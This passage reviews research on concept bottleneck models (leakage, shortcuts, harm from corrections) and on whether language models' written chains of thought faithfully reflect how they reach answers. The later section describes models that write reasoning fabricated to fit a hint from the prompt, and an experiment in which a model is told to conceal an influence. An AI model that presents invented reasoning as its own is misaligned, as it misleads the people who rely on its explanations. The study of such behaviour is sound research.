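Although the limit on the dataset of 3D shapes was 86%, a soft CBM with a linear head reached 99.8%, while a hard CBM stayed at 85%. The soft model's scores evidently carried the part of the rule that its head could not represent, so the head's weights would give a misleading account of how the model decides.

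A head can also learn a rule that works for the encoder's scores but not for the true values. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" when at least two of three concepts are present, and the encoder scores every present concept 0.6 and every absent concept 0, so its concept accuracy is perfect. A head trained on these scores can learn to add them and output "yes" when the sum exceeds 0.9, because two present concepts make 1.2 and one makes 0.6. Given true values of 0 and 1, the same head outputs "yes" when only one concept is present, which is wrong for three of the eight possible combinations.

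Parisini and colleagues observed a similar mismatch on artificial data with the same two-out-of-three rule. One CBM that passed logits to its head had 99.5% concept accuracy, but replacing the logits with true concept values lowered its task accuracy by 30 percentage points. In their example with 3D shapes, the drop was 67 points.

### Rules that hold only in the training data

A rule can give the right answer on every training example and still fail on new ones. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) study "joint reasoning shortcuts" in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. A model with such a shortcut fits the training answers perfectly even though its concepts, its rule or both differ from the intended ones.

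In their main example, a model receives images of two handwritten digits and must predict whether their sum is odd. The digits are the concepts. The training pairs are even–even, odd–odd and odd–even, but never even–odd. A model could then reduce each digit to 1 if it is odd and 0 if it is even, and subtract the second number from the first. This gives 0, 0 and 1 for the training pairs, all correct. For an even digit followed by an odd one, it gives −1, but the right answer is 1. The right rule is again exclusive-or, applied to whether each digit is odd. Leaving out one of its four combinations lets a linear rule fit the other three.

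*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), a tutorial on reasoning shortcuts, uses the same example and describes joint shortcuts as a problem for models without concept labels. Bortolotti and colleagues tested how much such labels help. They trained CBMs on the three kinds of pairs, with and without labels for the digits. In some cases they also trained the head directly on the true digits and the correct answers. The figures are F1 scores.

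| Extra training | Decisions, familiar pairs | Decisions, even–odd pairs | Head given true digits, even–odd pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| Head on true digits | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Digit labels | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

With digit labels alone, the model made almost perfect decisions on familiar pairs but scored 0.40 on even–odd pairs. The rule itself was at fault, since the head did badly even with the true digits (last column). With both kinds of training, the model handled the new pairs well, but its head scored only 0.69 on true digits, with large differences between runs. The head worked better with the encoder's output than with the digits that output was supposed to represent.

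Bortolotti and colleagues explain that labelling every concept guarantees, in theory, that a model learns the intended concepts, but not that it learns the intended rule for making decisions from them. If two concepts almost always occur together, the decision head can use either. Suppose that in the training photographs, every bird with a striped chest has a white throat and every bird with a plain chest has a dark throat. An expert would identify the birds by their chests, but a head that uses the throat instead makes no training errors. It will misidentify a plain-chested bird with a white throat, even though the model has detected both features correctly.

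Learning the rule along with the concepts greatly increases the number of possible shortcuts. For the odd-or-even task with digits from 0 to 4 and no concept labels, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 shortcuts if the developer supplies the right rule and about 100,000 if the model has to learn it. They also find that models tend to learn rules much simpler than the intended one.

Some tasks have no shortcuts. When the model had to give the sum of the two digits instead of saying whether it was odd, a CBM without concept labels scored 0.99 for its concepts and 1.00 for its rule. On the odd-or-even task with all four kinds of pairs, the same design scored 0.90 for its decisions but 0.09 for its concepts and 0.54 for its rule. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that if a task has no shortcuts, under certain assumptions any model that fits the training data perfectly must have the intended concepts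 and rule, apart from differences in naming. The assumptions include that the input determines the concepts and the concepts determine the answer.

CUB is far from that situation. Its class-level labels cover at most 200 of the 2^112 possible combinations of concept values, so a head trained on them could learn any of a vast number of rules that give the same outputs for those combinations but different outputs for others. This matters in ordinary use because one wrong concept can produce a combination that no bird in the training data had.

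## When correcting a concept repairs the decision and when it makes it worse

If a CBM misses a bone spur, a radiologist can mark the spur and get a new grade, which should be at least as good as the old one. If the concepts are complete, and the head uses only their values and applies the right rule, then true values for every concept must produce the right decision. If decisions are still wrong after every concept is corrected, at least one of those conditions has failed, so corrections can also test the model.

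Koh and colleagues ran this test in 2020. On knee X-rays, correcting two concepts cut the typical error in the predicted grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections did little for a jointly trained model whose training had put nearly all the weight on the grade. On birds, the joint model had the lowest concept error and species error of the three CBMs before any corrections. Corrections made the independent and sequential models more accurate but not the joint model, whose head received logits. Giving that head probabilities instead solved the problem but led to the higher initial error described earlier.

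The contrast that Parisini and colleagues found between two equally accurate models of 3D shapes also appeared on drawings of simple flat shapes. Using the true concept values lowered one model's accuracy by 14 percentage points but did not lower the other's.

### How a true value can break a right decision

A correction can erase information that the head uses. In the earlier example, the head distinguishes species A from species B by the size of the "hooked beak" score, with a higher score meaning A. When a person confirms that each bird has a hooked beak, every score becomes 1 and the head always predicts A. If the species are equally common, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, even though every concept prediction was already correct.

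A correction can also do harm when it erases nothing. Suppose the right answer Y is whether the bird has a striped chest, so Y = C, and half the birds have one. The encoder gives the wrong chest score, 0 instead of 1 or 1 instead of 0, in the 10% of photographs taken against the light. The head also receives a hidden input, which is 1 when the bird is backlit and 0 otherwise. During training, the head has learned to reverse the chest score when the hidden input is 1 and to use it unchanged otherwise.

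| Share of photographs | True concept and right answer | Predicted score | Hidden input | Decision before correction | Decision after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 45% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | **0** |
| 5% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **1** |

Before correction, 90% of the scores and 100% of the decisions are right. If a person corrects every score while the hidden input stays fixed, all the scores are right but only 90% of the decisions are. The head still reverses the score for backlit birds, so correcting a wrong score makes a right decision wrong.

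The concept list in this example is complete. The leakage score for single concepts would also be zero, because the chest score carries 0.531 bits about the answer, less than the full bit in the true concept. The hidden input alone carries no information about the answer. The two are informative only in combination, and the correction changes only one of them.

With the same encoder, a head that ignored the hidden input would make 90% of decisions correctly before correction and 100% afterwards. But no head with only these two inputs can be perfect both before and after correction. When both inputs are 1, the right decision is 0 if the encoder produced the score and 1 if a person did, and the head has no input that distinguishes the two cases. Adding an input that marks which values came from a person would remove the conflict.

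### The case for benign leakage

Examples like these have led many researchers to treat leakage as something to eliminate. Espinosa Zarlenga argues against this in a position paper for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. The argument has four premises:

1. Concept lists are usually incomplete.
2. A model with an incomplete list can be accurate only if it uses information that the true concept values lack.
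3. A model can keep that information apart from the concepts, so that a correction changes a concept and leaves the rest intact.
4. Training the model on fully corrected concepts encourages this separation.

Most real datasets seem to support the first premise, which is empirical. The second follows from what incompleteness means, but it justifies allowing leakage only if accuracy matters enough to outweigh the loss of transparency in the decision. Espinosa Zarlenga assumes it does, citing user studies in which people put accuracy first.

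The third premise rests on a definition. Split the representation of each concept i into a part C̄ᵢ, which a correction changes, and a remainder Rᵢ. Leakage is "benign" if two conditions hold:

- **Sufficiency:** I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C). The remainders together contain everything in the input X that helps with the decision and that the true concepts lack.
- **Localisation:** I(Y;C̄ᵢ|Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ). The subscript −i means "all concepts except i". What concept i adds to the decision sits in the part that a correction changes.

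If species A and B differ only in a wing bar that is missing from the concept list, sufficiency requires the remainder to record the wing bar. Localisation requires the information about "striped chest" to be in the chest score, where a person can change it, and not also in the remainder.

For the fourth premise, the developer adds a term, usually written L_int, to the training objective. This term is the average decision loss when every concept has its true value. Independent training also fits the head to true values, but without giving it the extra information. Espinosa Zarlenga proves that minimising L_int maximises I(Y;R|C), the quantity in the sufficiency condition. The proof assumes that the head can represent the best possible rule and that corrections are already localised, so it establishes nothing about localisation.

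The paper instead offers a hypothesis for localisation. Neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and reading a concept from the place where training keeps writing its true value is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. In one experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga overwrote 22 internal units of an opaque network with true concept values during training, without penalising wrong concept predictions. Corrections then made the network more accurate, and the units' own outputs predicted their concepts with an average AUC of 0.81. This supports the hypothesis, though ordinary concept training achieved 0.94 on the same task.

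The main evidence comes from the earlier comparison on CUB with only 22 concepts, in which a hybrid named 73.3% of species correctly and a strict model 47.6%. Espinosa Zarlenga had trained that hybrid with this objective, and corrections raised its accuracy further. Three kinds of model benefited from corrections only when trained with the objective: large hybrids, joint models that pass on logits, and concept embedding models (CEMs) without their usual training corrections. CEMs normally get a similar benefit because their training replaces a random quarter of the concept predictions with true values.

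Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species in each model's head. On average, the hybrid shared 4.31 of the five with the strict model, nearly as many as the 4.45 shared by two strict models trained from different random starts. A hybrid trained without the objective shared only 2.01 with the strict model. Since only 22 of the 522 inputs to the hybrid's head were concepts, the overlap is good evidence that the objective makes the head give weight to named concepts.

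It is much weaker evidence that the two models decide the same way. Five concepts with a weight of 2 can add at most 10 points to a species' total, whereas 500 unnamed inputs with a weight of 0.1 and values around 1 can add 50. The unnamed inputs must strongly affect some decisions, because the hybrid is much more accurate than the strict model.

The objective also failed to help jointly trained soft CBMs in a harder test, which used 9 of the 85 concepts in a dataset of animal photographs. These models started out more accurate than strict CBMs but lost accuracy as their concepts were corrected. They keep the extra information in the concept scores, so each correction erases some of it, as in the hooked-beak example. The third premise holds only in an architecture where corrections don't affect the extra information.

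### Intervention harm

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, October 2026) responds to this argument. Espinosa Zarlenga is one of its five authors. Another, Christopher Banerji, also worked on the leakage measures of Parisini and colleagues, so the paper is more a joint revision by people from both sides of the dispute than an attack from outside.

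Verghese and colleagues define the harm from correcting a set of concepts S as

η(S) = R_S − R_∅,

where R_S is the average decision loss once the concepts in S have their true values, and R_∅ is the average loss with no corrections. The extra information stays fixed throughout. A positive η(S) means that the corrections did harm. Endpoint harm is the value after correcting every concept, and partial harm is the value after correcting only some.

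Their theorem states that this harm can be as large as one likes even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as nearly as one likes. The proof constructs a case with one named concept C and one relevant factor U that is missing from the list. Both are fair coin tosses with values 0 and 1, and the right output is the number

Y = C + bU, with b greater than 1.

The encoder gets C wrong with probability p. The extra input Z is 0 if the predicted concept equals U and 1 otherwise, so the head can compute U by comparing Z with the predicted concept.

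In a case with b = 10, p = 0.01, C = 1 and U = 0, the right output is 1. The encoder wrongly predicts 0 for C. This prediction equals U, so Z is 0. The head correctly infers that U is 0 and outputs 0, which is off by 1. When a person corrects the concept to 1, it no longer matches Z, so the head infers that U is 1 and outputs 1 + 10 = 11, which is off by 10.

The corrections leave the share of wrong outputs at 1% but make the errors larger, which raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1. In general, the harm is (b² − 1)p, which grows without limit as b increases. A choice between species has no comparable scale of error, so we can infer little from the theorem about how often corrections would make such a decision wrong.

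The example of the backlit birds fills this gap. The photograph adds no information once the true chest value is known, so both sides of the sufficiency condition are zero and it holds exactly. Localisation also holds exactly, with one bit on each side. Yet corrections raise the share of wrong decisions from zero to 10%.

Espinosa Zarlenga had written that benign leakage alone can't guarantee that corrections help, because the result also depends on the head. The original paper presents the two conditions as necessary, not sufficient. The theorem refutes only the stronger reading, that a developer who has verified both conditions can assume corrections are safe.

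### Correcting some concepts but not others

Training on fully corrected concepts controls the model's decisions when every concept has been corrected. Few users will correct them all, since a model may have hundreds of concepts and a user will usually check a handful.

Partial corrections can do harm even in a strict model with complete concepts and the right rule. Suppose a bird belongs to species A if it has a striped chest or a hooked beak but not both. Poor light makes the encoder get both concepts wrong in 10% of photographs, and it gets both right in the rest. Reversing both values never changes the answer under this rule, so every decision is right. Correcting only the chest makes 10% of decisions wrong, and correcting the beak as well makes them right again. The endpoint harm is zero, so a test that corrected all the concepts at once would not detect the harm from correcting only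 one.

Verghese and colleagues first looked for partial harm in artificial data with five named concepts and between 2 and 15 relevant factors missing from the list. They trained 10,500 hybrid models and tested every order of correction. Without an added training objective, 84% of the orders passed through a state worse than making no corrections. Training on fully corrected concepts eliminated average endpoint harm but not partial harm. As the missing factors became more important to the decision, endpoint harm and the share of harmful orders both rose, but the largest partial harm did not.

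To reduce partial harm, Verghese and colleagues add a monotonic objective:

L_mono = average of max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it).

During training, the program corrects a random set of concepts, then one more. It applies a penalty only if that last correction increases the loss. The penalty can change the head and the unnamed inputs but not the concept predictions, because the model could otherwise avoid the penalty by changing them. On the artificial data, adding this penalty to endpoint training cut the largest partial harm by up to 99.7%. The penalty reduced endpoint harm less than endpoint training did, so the two work best together.

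The researchers repeated the test on CUB with 80 different lists of 50 concepts. They trained three hybrid models per list and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Ordinary training led to an average endpoint harm of 0.0198, while endpoint training led to an average gain of 0.0019. The table compares endpoint training alone with the combination.

| Measure | Endpoint objective only | Endpoint and monotonic objectives |
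|---|---|---|
| Largest partial harm, on average | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Orders with a harmful intermediate state | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Right species before corrections | 78.2% | 78.1% |
| Mean squared concept error | 0.156 | 0.146 |

The percentages of harmful orders count any rise in loss above 0.00000001, so a high percentage doesn't mean the harm is large. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right species. If that probability is 60%, a rise of 0.0054 in the loss lowers it to about 59.7%. The experiment shows convincingly that endpoint training leaves partial harm and that the monotonic objective reduces it, but it doesn't show that the remaining harm would matter to a user.

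The benefits were just as small. After endpoint training, correcting all 50 concepts would raise a probability of 60% to about 60.1%. These hybrids evidently made little use of the named concepts, or of what the corrections added to them. A model that ignored its concepts altogether would have no intervention harm and a monotonic penalty of zero, so low harm is worth having only if corrections also produce a gain.

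Verghese and colleagues attribute much of the harm from partial correction to unfamiliar combinations. Correcting one concept while leaving related concepts and the extra information unchanged can give the head an input unlike anything in its training data. They acknowledge that correcting concepts in random order, as they did, produces some implausible combinations, and that real users would choose concepts less randomly.

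One remedy is to update related concepts when a person corrects one. For example, marking a bird's crown as black makes a black throat more likely. A stochastic CBM does this by representing the dependencies between concepts with random logits, but *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that the stochastic CBM's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 fell after the first few corrections. When the model is very uncertain about a concept, correcting it moves its logit a long way, which can push other concepts in the wrong direction.

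The paper's own model instead learns a set of typical concept combinations, such as "black wings and a black body". After a correction, it uses Bayes' rule to recalculate how likely each combination is. With the same corrections, its accuracy rose steadily on both datasets. On CUB, it reached 96.9% after five corrections of the most uncertain concepts, compared with 87.5% for the stochastic CBM and 76.8% for a hard CBM that changes only the corrected concepts. Its training objective includes a term that fits the head to true concept values, much like endpoint training. Adding the same term to a hard CBM on CIFAR-10 raised its accuracy, averaged over all numbers of corrections, from 81.9% to 82.9%.

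### Good corrections do not rule out leakage

According to Parisini and colleagues, a model that gets worse after its concepts are corrected must have leakage, but a model that improves may have it too. They describe poor results after correction as a sign of leakage with perfect specificity but poor sensitivity.

The first half is slightly overstated. In the earlier example of a head that adds up scores of 0.6, the scores contain no information beyond the true concept values, yet correcting them to 1 produces wrong answers. Failed corrections therefore show that the head doesn't work with true concept values, and leakage is only one possible reason.

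Parisini and colleagues found that concept embedding models (CEMs) could lose no accuracy when given true concept values, even though the vectors that a correction selects had severe leakage.

They also describe a subtler problem, alignment leakage, in models that see corrections during training. Each concept has a "present" vector and an "absent" vector, and the one that matches the concept's true value may contain more information about the decision. Suppose species A and B both have hooked beaks, and the "present" vector identifies the species while the "absent" vector contains only noise. If the model gives the hooked beak a score of 0.5, it mixes the two vectors equally, and the noise may lead it to the wrong species. Confirming that the beak is hooked removes the noise and repairs the decision, even though beak shape can't distinguish A from B. Parisini and colleagues measured this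 effect in one artificial dataset but not in two image datasets. In the artificial dataset, it was stronger in models that saw more corrections during training.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* compares a model's accuracy when the head uses the model's own concept predictions with its accuracy when every concept is set to its labelled value. If the head uses what the concepts mean, accuracy should be at least as high with the labelled values. Using the labelled values made the paper's own model, a hard CBM and a stochastic CBM more accurate on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but sharply reduced the accuracy of label-free CBM.

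The decline is already visible after a few dozen of the 143 concepts on CIFAR-10, revealed in random order:

| Model | No corrections | 10 corrections | 50 corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's own model | 87.7% | 88.5% | 89.9% |
| Hard CBM | 86.8% | 87.4% | 89.3% |
| Label-free CBM | 86.7% | 85.1% | 77.8% |

The three models are almost equally accurate before anyone corrects their concepts. Label-free CBM had also kept nearly all its accuracy on CIFAR-100 when trained on shuffled concept labels, so two different tests point to leakage in the same design.

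The size of Label-free CBM's decline is harder to interpret. Its concepts are continuous activations, so they have no natural value for "present" or "absent". The researcher instead used the average activation of training images with the same label, and combining 50 of these averages may create an input that no real image would produce. The labels also come from CLIP, so some of the "true" values are wrong.

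### Objections about explanation and safety

In *Position*, the conference slides for the benign leakage argument, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) lists three claims against leakage: that it makes corrections unreliable, makes models less interpretable, and creates safety risks. The slides raise doubts only about the first two.

The interpretability objection to leaky models is that a person who sees the concept scores can't reconstruct a decision that also depends on other information. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that this objection is unfalsifiable because the field has no agreed way to measure interpretability, and adds that leaky models do as well as strict ones on the usual substitute measures, such as concept AUC and the effect of corrections.

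A suitable test is whether the model's decisions can be rebuilt from the displayed scores alone. Saralajew and colleagues tested concept embedding models (CEMs) this way and found a clear gap between the rebuilt decisions and the models' own. Concept AUC can't detect such a gap because it measures whether the scores are right, not whether they produced the decision.

Even when the concept list is incomplete, the concepts can fully explain a strict model's prediction, because its head receives nothing else. They leave part of a leaky model's prediction unexplained. The objection that an incomplete list prevents any model from fully explaining its predictions confuses why a model predicted A with why the bird is an A. The concepts can't explain the latter if A and B have identical concept values.

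Espinosa Zarlenga's last and more persuasive reply is that a partial explanation still has value, experts often give partial explanations too, and a strict model may be too inaccurate to use. A well-trained hybrid is the better choice for someone who mainly needs to identify the right species and wants the option of giving hints. But it isn't the better choice for someone who has to verify that a decision rests on permitted grounds, because the display doesn't show how much of any given decision came from the unnamed inputs.

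Extra information raises a safety objection because it may include misleading shortcuts, which can also make a model unfair or compromise privacy. Espinosa Zarlenga considers this concern legitimate but sets it aside because shortcuts affect neural networks in general. That is true, but corrections can also fail on unfamiliar inputs in a way specific to models with extra information.

*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025), by Espinosa Zarlenga and four colleagues, examines that failure by studying what corrections do when inputs differ from the training data, for example because an image is noisy. In a CEM, the noise affects both the concept scores and the vectors behind them. A person can correct every score, but the vectors still come from the noisy image and can keep the decision wrong. The paper calls this leakage poisoning. A strict CBM avoids it once all the concepts are right, because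 the head then receives the same input as for a clean image with the same concepts.

The paper proposes a model called MixCEM, which learns to use the extra information only when it resembles what the model saw in training. The paper reports that this made the model more accurate on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, with and without corrections. Endpoint and monotonic training don't guarantee gains on unfamiliar inputs, because both minimise losses on the training data. In their CUB experiments, Verghese and colleagues used training and test photographs from the same collection, so we can't tell from their results whether corrections would still be safe on photographs from a different camera or in worse weather, when users are most likely to need them.

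### Where the true values come from

Most of these experiments simulate a person who is always right, and on CUB the simulation often provides more information than a person could by correcting only what the photograph shows. With class-level labels, each correction adds a fact about the species, whether or not it is visible in the photograph. After enough corrections the species is almost certain, which helps explain why models exceed 95% accuracy.

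Differences in labels may also explain part of the disagreement over how useful corrections are. Espinosa Zarlenga found large gains from corrections in the main CUB experiments, which used class-level labels, while Verghese and colleagues used per-image labels and found almost none. Their models also differed in other ways, including the image network and the weight on endpoint training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

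*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* simulates users' mistakes by reversing a random 10% or 20% of their answers. The last three columns give accuracy averaged over every number of corrections, from none to all, with the most uncertain concepts corrected first.

| Model and data | No corrections | All answers right | 10% of answers wrong | 20% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper's own model, birds (CUB) | 72.4% | 99.3% | 95.9% | 82.3% |
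| Hard CBM, birds (CUB) | 67.3% | 96.0% | 92.9% | 83.0% |
| Paper's own model, CIFAR-10 | 71.5% | 84.5% | 76.8% | 67.3% |
| Hard CBM, CIFAR-10 | 68.8% | 81.9% | 75.1% | 66.6% |

On CIFAR-10, corrections from a user who is wrong 20% of the time make both models less accurate on average than no corrections at all. The paper's own model gets only about 13.5% of those concepts wrong by itself, so such a user adds more errors than they fix. On CUB, a user with the same error rate still clearly improves accuracy, even though the model gets only 4% of concepts wrong. This is probably because the correct class-level answers all support the same species, while the random errors support different ones.

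A model can allow for mistaken answers if it is given the error rate. With this information and a 20% error rate, the paper's own model averaged 93.7% accuracy on CUB and 78.5% on CIFAR-10, because an answer that conflicts with the others changes its estimate only slightly. The hard CBM was given the same information as inputs of 0.8 and 0.2 in place of 1 and 0, and its average accuracy on CUB fell from 83.0% to 75.5%.

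## What faithfulness requires, and why correct steps do not show it

Unlike a strict CBM, a language model can reach its answer without using the intermediate results it writes out. Anyone who uses its written steps to explain the answer therefore has to show separately that those steps produced it.

### Faithfulness and its neighbours

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast of whether someone will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge will trust reasons that played no part in the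 forecast.

Several other properties are easy to confuse with faithfulness.

| Property | Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Are the steps true and is the answer right? | The facts |
| Logical validity | Does each step follow from the question and the earlier steps? | The text |
| Plausibility | Does the text convince a reader? | Readers' reactions |
| Support from a source | Does the document supplied with the question back up each step? | The text and the document |
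| Faithfulness | Do the steps report what produced the answer? | How the model behaves or computes |

Only faithfulness requires evidence about the model itself. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise against testing it by asking people to rate explanations or by comparing explanations with the right answers. They also don't accept better decisions by users as evidence of faithfulness. For example, a system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would soon learn which answers to trust, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decides.

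Some papers use "faithfulness" differently. *C²-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) applies it to chains in which each step follows logically and no essential inference is missing. *FACT-E* (2026) counts an erroneous step as a failure of faithfulness. These properties are useful, but a chain could have them and still have no effect on the model's answer.

An explanation shorter than the computation must leave something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set a workable standard, requiring the steps to identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they relate. One of their four requirements is soundness, meaning that the steps follow the rules of good reasoning. They say soundness is not strictly required, since a model can reason badly, but then call all four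 requirements jointly necessary. Soundness can't be necessary, because a faithful record of bad reasoning would itself be unsound.

### Four combinations, each with two explanations

Barez and colleagues use the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The third side is 13 cm, so the perimeter is 30 cm. The table extends their example to every combination of correct and incorrect steps and answers.

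| Steps | Answer | Faithful if | Unfaithful if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right: the sides are 5, 12 and 13 | Right: 30 | The model adds the three sides | The model remembers the answer from its training data and would give it whatever the steps were |
| Right: the sides are 5, 12 and 13 | Wrong: 32 | The model tries to add the sides and slips | The prompt contains the false hint "5 + 12 + 13 = 32", and the model copies it without mentioning it |
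| Wrong: "the longest side is always 1 cm longer than the next" | Right: 30 | The model uses this false rule, which happens to work here | The model applies Pythagoras' theorem internally and writes the false rule afterwards |
| Wrong: the third side is 16 | Wrong: 33 | The model adds 5, 12 and 16 | The prompt suggests 33, and the model picks 16 to make the sum fit |

The two cases in each row can produce exactly the same text, so even a reader who checks every step can't tell them apart.

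Barez and colleagues describe a real example similar to the last case, in which the prompt for a trigonometry problem suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote a calculation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal activity indicated that it had started from the hint and chosen an intermediate value of 0.8 so that the calculation would give 4.

Sometimes the text itself shows that the model did not follow its written steps. In another of their examples, a model writes that the third side is 16, then adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" without comment. The text omits the calculation that replaced 16 with 13. The answer is right, but following the written steps literally would not produce it.

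### Does a right answer make faithful steps more likely?

In *FAITHCOT-BENCH*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to count how often faithfulness and correctness go together. They gave four language models questions on logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biomedicine, and two experts judged whether each chain of thought reflected the model's reasoning. Under the instructions, a chain could be faithful even if some steps contained errors, or unfaithful even if every step was correct, for example if the model had chosen its answer first and built the steps to justify it.

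| | Faithful steps | Unfaithful steps |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

Of the 790 chains with a right answer, 23% were unfaithful, and of the 393 with a wrong answer, 48% were faithful. Knowing whether the answer was right reduced uncertainty about faithfulness by only 0.057 bits out of 0.91.

Even this weak link may partly reflect how the experts judged faithfulness. They could not observe the models' internal reasoning, so they looked for signs in the text, such as skipped steps, unexplained reversals and one-sided arguments. A skipped step can make an answer wrong whether or not the chain is faithful. Some of the judgements are also hard to follow. In one chain, the model traces "coma" to a Greek word for deep sleep, concludes that the word did not originally stand for a phrase, and answers correctly. The experts marked this chain as unfaithful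 for overturning earlier reasoning, but its steps contain no obvious reversal.

Shen and colleagues also tested automatic methods against the experts' labels. Language models that read the chains usually agreed with the experts more often than tests of the answering model's behaviour did. This could be because the behavioural tests are poor, or because the labels mainly describe the text.

*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) examined whether reasoning steps are supported by a source. Ten models answered questions about supplied passages, and people labelled a step unfaithful if it was not stated in the passages and did not follow from them. Of the reasoning chains with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer.

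The figure shows that unsupported steps can accompany right answers, but it gives little evidence of whether the steps produced those answers. In one case, a model needed to identify a football club's city and wrote that Bromma is a district of Stockholm. The step was true but counted as unfaithful because the passages did not mention it. If the model used that fact, though, the step accurately reported its reasoning. In another case, a model first misread an argument about fraud, then pointed out the problem and chose the right option. The chain may still accurately record the model's reasoning, including the error and its correction.

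The 49.5% also does not apply to chains in general. Pham and colleagues chose the 437 chains in their test set because three language models had disagreed about them.

Their training experiment gives a clearer reason not to judge steps by answers. When they rewarded a small model only for good answers, its answers improved, but the share of its steps that another language model judged to be supported fell from 67.7% to 63.6%. Adding a reward for supported steps raised that share to 74.6% and improved the answers further. The answer-only reward also lowered the share in the largest of the three models they trained, but not in the middle one.

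Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, avoid human judgements of faithfulness. They have a language model work out which earlier steps are needed to derive each step, then measure which earlier steps the answering model in fact relies on when it predicts that step. For a step Aᵢ, the comparison uses two quantities:

- D₁ = I(Aᵢ; other earlier steps | question, needed steps)
- D₂ = I(Aᵢ; needed steps | question)

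The unfaithfulness score, D₁/(D₁ + D₂), is the share of the model's reliance that the logic of the text does not account for. If a step's dependence is 1.9 bits on the steps it needs (D₂) and 0.1 bits on other steps (D₁), the score is 5%. Liu and colleagues calculate the score for the final answer and for the whole chain.

To see whether unfaithful chains are more often wrong, they compared the unfaithfulness scores of chains with wrong answers and chains with right ones. Each figure below is the probability that a random chain with a wrong answer scores higher than a random chain with a right one, minus the probability that it scores lower. Zero means no difference, and a positive number means chains with wrong answers tend to have higher unfaithfulness scores. All results come from one model, Qwen3-30B.

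| Questions | Unfaithfulness of the answer | Unfaithfulness of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | −0.12 | 0.19 |
| Harder mathematics (Omni-MATH-2) | −0.12 | 0.15 |
| Facts from several articles (2WikiMultiHopQA) | 0.25 | −0.18 |

Both measures change sign between mathematics and factual questions, and Liu and colleagues found no consistent pattern in other models either. Unfaithfulness of the answer was more closely related to uncertainty, and models with higher unfaithfulness scores on an answer were less sure of it (rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80).

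The score did respond to a hidden influence. When the researchers told the model that an expert agreed with its original answer, and instructed it not to mention this, the answer's score rose on all three datasets, including from 3.1% to 5.0% on MATH. But both quantities in the formula take the question as given, so the score measures how a model uses its earlier steps, not how much of the answer comes straight from the question. Answers that bypass the steps may therefore be wrong more often or not, even though the score had no consistent link with correctness.

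### When the steps point to A and the answer is B

A wrong answer after correct steps may look like proof that the steps were only for show. The argument runs as follows:

1. The stated steps are true.
2. They support answer A.
3. The model answered B.
4. Therefore the steps did not produce the answer.

A model can follow a false step as well as a true one, so its faithfulness depends on what the steps imply, not on whether they are true. If true steps imply A and the model answers B, their truth shows only that B is wrong.

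Reasoning steps can support one answer without ruling out another. Suppose a model has to name a bird from a written description, choosing between two equally common species. It writes that the bird has a striped chest, as do all birds of species A and half of species B. These steps favour A by two to one, but one striped bird in three is still a B. The model could use every step and still answer B because the description also mentions a marsh where B is more common.

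In that case the steps helped to produce the answer, so the conclusion is false, but the model left out the deciding factor. Researchers disagree about what to call this. Barez and colleagues require a faithful explanation to include every critical factor. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain that omits an influence may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since a short text can't be expected to list everything. The stricter view is better here, because someone who asks why the model chose B over A needs to know about the marsh.

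An apparent mismatch can also come from a harmless gap in the written steps. If the steps give the triangle's perimeter as 30 cm and the question asks for millimetres, the model may answer 300 without writing down the conversion. Readers can easily miss such gaps. Mittal and Arike removed 70% of the middle steps from correct mathematical solutions, and three language models still rated the shortened solutions about 3 out of 4 for completeness on average.

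Even when the steps clearly imply A, the model may make a mistake in the last inference. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) reports 31 logic problems on which Claude Sonnet 4 wrote only correct steps and then stated the wrong answer. A model can also give the wrong answer by chance, because language models usually pick each word at random according to its probability. If the steps raise the probability of A from 50% to 90%, they have strongly influenced the answer, yet about one run in ten will still end in B.

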